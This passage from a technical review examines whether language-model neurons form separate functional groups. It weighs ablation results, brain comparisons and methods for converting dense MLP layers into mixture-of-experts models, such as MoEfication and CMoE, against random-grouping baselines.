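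In the two larger models, removing ten networks reduced accuracy on most tasks to zero or nearly zero. Random guessing would get about half the answers right on a task such as telling positive from negative film reviews, so a score of zero means that the model stopped producing usable answers. These networks seem to be necessary for writing text at all, and the experiment provides no evidence that any of them belongs to a particular ability. Liu, Gao and colleagues ran the random control only on GPT-2, so it is also unclear how fragile the larger models are in general.

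### Comparisons with brain networks

The studies disagree about how models compare with the human brain. Han and colleagues see the same modular organisation as in humans. Bhandari and colleagues find models closer to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on one another. At least some of this disagreement comes from the size of the units compared, which are single neurons in the first study and matrices with tens of millions of weights in the second.

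One hypothesis is that specialisation saves the brain energy, because only a few neurons have to be active for each task. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so if models specialise anyway, saving energy can't be the only possible cause. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation instead prevents interference between computations. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require grammar, deduction and a guess at someone's motives all at once, and separate neurons would keep these computations from disturbing one another.

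Avoiding interference would explain why domains use separate neurons, but not why tasks within a domain share them. Two steps of the same calculation are even more likely to occur together than grammar and arithmetic are, so they should need separation just as much. Tasks within a domain most likely share neurons because they reuse the same intermediate results.

The comparison also depends on how Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains. They call these assignments well-motivated hypotheses, and many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. By scanning people while they perform the same tasks, researchers could compare the overlap for each pair of tasks in people and in models, without first dividing the tasks into domains.

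## Cutting trained networks into experts along lines of co-activation

If neurons worked in separate co-active groups, engineers could cut an MLP layer into those groups and run only a few on each token, with little loss of accuracy. If the groups overlapped, the same cut would lose more accuracy or save less computation. In the invented example of four neurons that carry six features, cutting the layer into A with B and C with D works for the features AB and CD, which each need only one half. The other four features need one neuron from each half, so both halves have to run.

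A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large MLP with many small ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Some designs add a shared expert that runs on every token, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes.

Liu and colleagues had such a layer in mind in their modular hypothesis for rare tokens. Engineers convert dense models, which run every neuron on every token, into this form to save computation. The results of these conversions also indicate how separable the neurons are.

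### MoEfication and the random baseline

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split the MLP layers of T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters into experts. T5 uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, and skipping it does not change the layer's output. In a T5 model with 700 million parameters, 90 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons.

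To find groups, the researchers linked every two neurons $n$ and $m$ with the weight

$$c_{nm} = \sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$. A partitioning algorithm then divided this graph into groups of 32 neurons with strong links inside each group. In the 700-million-parameter model, a layer of 4,096 neurons gave 128 groups. The researchers also trained a small network as the router. It predicts each group's total activation from the layer's input, and the model runs the groups with the highest predictions.

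The converted models kept over 95 per cent of their original performance while running 10 to 30 per cent of their neurons. The largest model kept nearly 98 per cent on two of the three main tasks with 10 per cent of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30 to 40 per cent for the same result.

Sparse activity could explain much of this result, so it may be weaker support for separate groups than it looks. The researchers also tried random groups and groups of neurons with similar input weights. The table gives the 700-million-parameter model's percentage accuracy with 20 per cent of the neurons running.

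| Grouping | Sentiment, trained router | Inference, trained router | Reading, trained router | Reading, ideal choice of groups | Reading, one-neuron router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 29.2 |
| Similar input weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 41.8 |
| Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 54.7 |
| Uncut model | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 | | |

Even random groups preserve most of the accuracy. If 5 per cent of the neurons are active, separate groups would hold them all in about 7 of the 128 groups, whereas random grouping would spread them over about 103. Running only 26 random groups must therefore miss many active neurons, yet with an ideal choice of groups it lowers reading comprehension by only 1.3 points. Evidently a few strongly active neurons account for most of the performance on this task. A small loss of accuracy from cutting a network into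 groups is weak evidence that the groups are separate, unless random groups do clearly worse.

When the router has to predict which groups to run, accuracy in reading comprehension falls by 6.3 points with random groups and by 2.3 with co-active ones, so the main advantage of co-active groups is that their activity is easier to predict. The last column supports this. It shows results when the router compares the input with the weights of one randomly chosen neuron from each group. Accuracy is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing with random groups, but 54.7 per cent with co-active ones, so a single neuron from a co-active group is a fairly good guide to when that group matters.

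Part of that result may come from neurons that are active on most inputs. The link weight, like a raw count of co-activations, favours these neurons, so the partition will tend to put them together, and a router can do well by running those groups almost every time. In the smallest T5 model, Zhang and colleagues found that the router selected some groups for more than 80 per cent of inputs and others for less than 10 per cent. With balanced use, it would have selected each group for 20 per cent.

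With a trained router, grouping neurons by input weights worked about as well as grouping them by co-activation. This is plausible because neurons with similar input weights respond to similar inputs, but the experiment therefore doesn't show that co-activation is a better basis for grouping.

### Whether the groups specialise by function

Two years later, much of the same team tested whether the groups were specialised. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used 576 yes-or-no distinctions, with 529 about word senses, 39 about factual relations and 8 from language tasks. For each distinction, they selected the 1 per cent of a layer's neurons whose activations best separated the two answers. They called a group functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than chance predicts.

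They applied this test to T5, cut into 16 groups per layer, and to Switch Transformer, a similar model trained with 16 experts from the start. The table gives the percentage of groups that were functional.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
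| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

A quarter of the random groups in T5 passed the test for word senses because it treats the 529 distinctions as independent. If a few neurons separate many of them well, any group that contains those neurons will pass. A fair test therefore compares the experts with random groups, and by that standard specialisation is modest for word senses and much clearer for facts and tasks. Some of this specialisation follows from the method, since MoEfication groups similar neurons, which tend to separate the same answers.

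Some individual neurons served more than one type of function. The neurons that were best for facts overlapped with those that were best for tasks more than they did in a model with random weights. A group can thus have a main function even though some of its neurons also serve another.

Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the 10 per cent of groups in the last four layers of T5 whose neurons best predicted several tasks, and the model did no better than guessing. When they added noise to more than 6 per cent of the neurons, targeting whole groups did more damage than targeting the same number of individually selected neurons. They infer that neurons in a group cooperate. The result could also reflect redundancy, because noise in a whole group may disable the neurons that could have replaced one another, as in the "an" community.

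In Switch Transformer, the effect was small. After fine-tuning on language tasks, the model scored 73.2 with all its experts, 74.5 with only the functional ones, and 72.8 with the same number of other experts. The functional experts were slightly better for their tasks but hardly necessary, at least after fine-tuning, during which the others could adapt.

Groups specialised early in training. The researchers ranked groups and single neurons by how well they predicted each function and compared the rankings at successive points. For groups, the correlation between successive rankings reached 0.9 after about 15 per cent of training, while single neurons took until about 75 per cent to stabilise. Random groups also stabilised later than the real ones, so the real groups' early stability did not come only from averaging over many neurons. This supports the researchers' view that training establishes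 a coarse division before it settles what each neuron does.

### Converting Llama and Qwen

Llama and Qwen use smooth activation functions, so few of their neurons have an activation of exactly zero, and skipping the weakly active ones removes many small contributions to a layer's output. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, and running a quarter of them leaves out about 8,250. If each skipped neuron contributed a vector of length 0.01 in an unrelated direction, their sum would have a length of about 0.9. A hundred strong neurons contributing vectors of length 0.3, also in unrelated directions, would have a sum of length 3.

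Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) developed CMoE, a method for converting such models into mixtures of experts, in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*. They recorded which ten neurons in a layer had the largest activations on each of 16,384 tokens. Most neurons were rarely in the top ten, but some nearly always were. CMoE puts the neurons most often in the top ten into shared experts, which run on every token, and clusters the rest by the tokens on which they were active. The router uses one typical neuron from each cluster to choose which clusters to run.

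The clustering measures co-activation rather poorly. It uses the distance

$$d_{ij} = n_i + n_j - 2n_{ij}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which each neuron is active and $n_{ij}$ is the number they share. Two neurons that are each active on 5 tokens and never coincide have a distance of 10. Two that are each active on 100 tokens and share 90 of them have a distance of 20, so the method treats them as less alike. The average neuron was among the top ten on only about 15 tokens, so many clusters may consist of neurons that are similar mainly in being rare.

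With three-quarters of the neurons running, CMoE raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.27 to 7.32. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Brief fine-tuning on the same kind of text lowered it to 5.92. This is a fairly small increase over the original model, but the same three of the eight experts ran on every token, plus three of the other five, so the result hardly tests whether the neurons form separate groups.

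Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *DOT-MoE*, tested a harder cut, with about a quarter of the neurons running. Their own method learns how to group neurons by giving each one an adjustable affinity for every group. It keeps the groups equal in size and trains the affinities and the router so that the converted model's predictions match the original's. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, where guessing would score about 37.5 per cent. "Retraining" means updating the model's weights on 1.2 billion tokens.

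| Model | Uncut | CMoE, before retraining | CMoE, after | Learned groups, before retraining | Learned groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.6 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 41.8 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 40.3 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 67.2 |

Before retraining, the CMoE models were only slightly better than guessing. The learned groups did much better, though their affinities and router had already been trained on about 460 million tokens. After retraining, every model was still at least 10 points below the original. Retraining also reduced the difference between the two methods to about 3 points in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the model can adapt considerably to a poor grouping.

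Some of the lost accuracy comes from activating the same number of experts in every layer. *Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) lets the number vary between layers and tokens while keeping the total constant. With learned groups, this raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 59.9 to 62.8 per cent, still far below the original model's 76.6.

### Co-activation compared with random and weight-based groups

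In a smaller experiment, Bamba and colleagues made the most direct comparison of groupings in these models. They cut the last MLP layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B into groups of 128 neurons, ran ten groups per token, and measured the mean squared error in the layer's output.

| Grouping | Error, Llama-2-7B | Error, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.62 | 2.91 |
| Importance, from activations and gradients | 2.92 | 0.43 |
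| Co-activation (CMoE) | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Learned | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Bamba and colleagues found that random groups of neurons had 17 to 19 times the error of CMoE's co-active groups. They were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to favor CMoE. Learned groups had half the error of the co-active ones. Bamba and colleagues argue that co-activation is only a proxy, because a neuron's effect also depends on its output vector. Shilov and colleagues' comparison supports this: groups based on activity explained far fewer predictions than groups based on contributions.

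The experiment covers only one layer, and the very active neurons may explain much of the gap. CMoE groups these neurons together, while a random partition scatters them over many groups, so skipping almost any group removes important neurons. To test whether co-activation matters apart from this effect, one could keep the same very active neurons running in every condition, divide only the rest at random or by co-activation, and train the same router for both. None of these studies reports that control.

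The comparison with weight-based groups has a similar problem. With the same type of router and 75 per cent of neurons running, Pei and colleagues' version of Llama-2-7B scored 44.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 37.3 and 39.2 for two weight-based groupings. But only their version had shared experts, so the gain can't be attributed to co-activation. Pei and colleagues also write that weight-based groups had worked better in MoEfication, but in that paper Zhang and colleagues reported nearly equal scores and judged co-activation the best overall.

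CMoE performed poorly when it divided layers more finely. When Bamba and colleagues split each layer of Qwen2.5-7B into 37 groups and ran nine of them, the model's perplexity exceeded 5,000. If the clusters had matched small, separate functional groups, a finer division should have made it easier to run only the relevant neurons. Learned groups improved with finer division, up to a point, so CMoE's clusters or its simple router may have caused the failure.

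### Shared neurons, retraining and overlap

*ExpertWeaver* (2026) likewise builds a shared expert from the neurons with the highest average activity. In CMoE, the selection was fairly stable across subjects, with 80 to 86 per cent of the shared expert's neurons in common between mathematics, science and program code. This is consistent with Shilov and colleagues' finding of always-on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which they had to set aside.

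A need for shared neurons is evidence against a complete division into separate groups. It is weaker evidence for overlapping codes like those found for compound words, because a neuron that runs on every token could have one general function, such as regulating confidence. The number of shared neurons also matters. Broveak and colleagues kept only one of 86 experts in Llama-2-7B always active, about 1 per cent of the layer, whereas CMoE kept between an eighth and three-eighths of the layer always active in the settings described here.

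The need for retraining is stronger evidence that the groups overlap, since separate groups would not require the weights to change. But the accuracy lost before retraining could also come from a poor router or from dropping many small contributions. A direct test would let each neuron belong to two or three groups while keeping the number of active neurons constant. If accuracy before retraining rose much more than it did with the same number of extra memberships assigned at random, the original groups probably overlapped.

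*ToMoE* describes its experts as already present in dense models because the method finds them without updating any weights. But any partition, even a random one, leaves the weights unchanged. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, claims more specifically that sparse mixture-of-experts layers approximate dense MLP layers well on a model's real activations but not on random Gaussian inputs, so the structure of the inputs matters as well as the weights. These sparse layers approximate what the dense layer computes, and the dense layer's own neurons could still work in overlapping groups.

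### Models trained with experts from the start

Training a model with experts might reduce the need for polysemantic neurons. If a router sends program code and romance novels to different experts, a neuron in the code expert never has to distinguish the two. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) report that models have more monosemantic features when a smaller share of their experts is active. Unlike in the dense toy networks, neither the sparsity nor the importance of features caused sudden changes in how these models represented them. They also found that experts organise around coherent combinations of features if the initial weights are suitable.

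Separation by the router is one possible reason. Another is that adding experts adds neurons, which leaves more room for each feature even if the routing has little to do with meaning. Comparing these models with dense models that have the same total number of neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

The neurons in an expert also need not be active together. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) finds that most activations inside the experts of conventionally trained models are small, and that a small set of strongly active neurons preserves most of a model's performance. Pei and colleagues split the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B already has into smaller ones. With a quarter of the neurons skipped and brief fine-tuning, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 75.6 to 68.6 per cent, compared with 66.5 to 60.6 in the dense Llama-2-7B. Choosing an expert therefore narrows down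 which neurons may be active on a token, but much of the selection still happens within the expert.
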